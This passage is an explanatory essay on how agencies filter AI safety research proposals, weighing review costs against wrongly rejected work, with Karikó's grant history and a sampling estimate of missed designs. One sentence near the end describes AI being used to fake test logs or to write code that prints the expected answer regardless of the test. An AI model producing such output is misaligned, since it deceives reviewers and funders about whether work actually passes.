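Such limits are easy to defend. Suppose an office receives 400 designs a year and spends six hours on each. That takes 2,400 hours, more than one full-time official can work. At 2,000 designs, the same review would take 12,000 hours, or about seven officials' time. Spending fifteen minutes on a two-page summary of each would take only 500 hours. Without a filter, good proposals would also have to wait behind hundreds of bad ones.

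But filters can reject important work. Katalin Karikó repeatedly failed to win grants for research on messenger RNA in the 1990s, and her university demoted her. Her work later helped make the main Covid-19 vaccines possible, and she shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2023. Karikó had a doctorate and a university laboratory, so someone with neither could expect a harder time. An unorthodox safety architecture may also be hard to explain in two pages, because its inventors must first explain why the usual assumptions are wrong.

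Successes like Karikó's are easy to remember, but nobody counts the rejected ideas that would have failed. Those successes show that reviewers make mistakes but not how often, so they aren't enough to decide how strict review should be.

The type of filter matters as well as its strictness. Requiring applicants to belong to a university saves time and gives the funder an institution to hold responsible for the money, but it excludes the three engineers whatever their results. Requiring a test that runs in twenty minutes also saves time, and the engineers can supply one, but this favours designs that a small team can build. A theoretical proposal like Scientist AI would need a different requirement, such as a short statement of its main theorem and a proof that software can check.

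AI can also help people get past these filters by inventing test logs or writing code that prints the right answer whatever happens in the test. A reviewer can catch some of this by changing the scenarios and rerunning the code.

An agency could estimate how many promising designs it rejects by giving a random sample of rejected summaries a full review. If it rejected 1,500 summaries in a year and experts found two promising designs in a sample of 50, the best estimate would be that it had rejected about 60. With such a small sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 7 to 200, but even that range would give the agency some basis for deciding whether to hire more reviewers.
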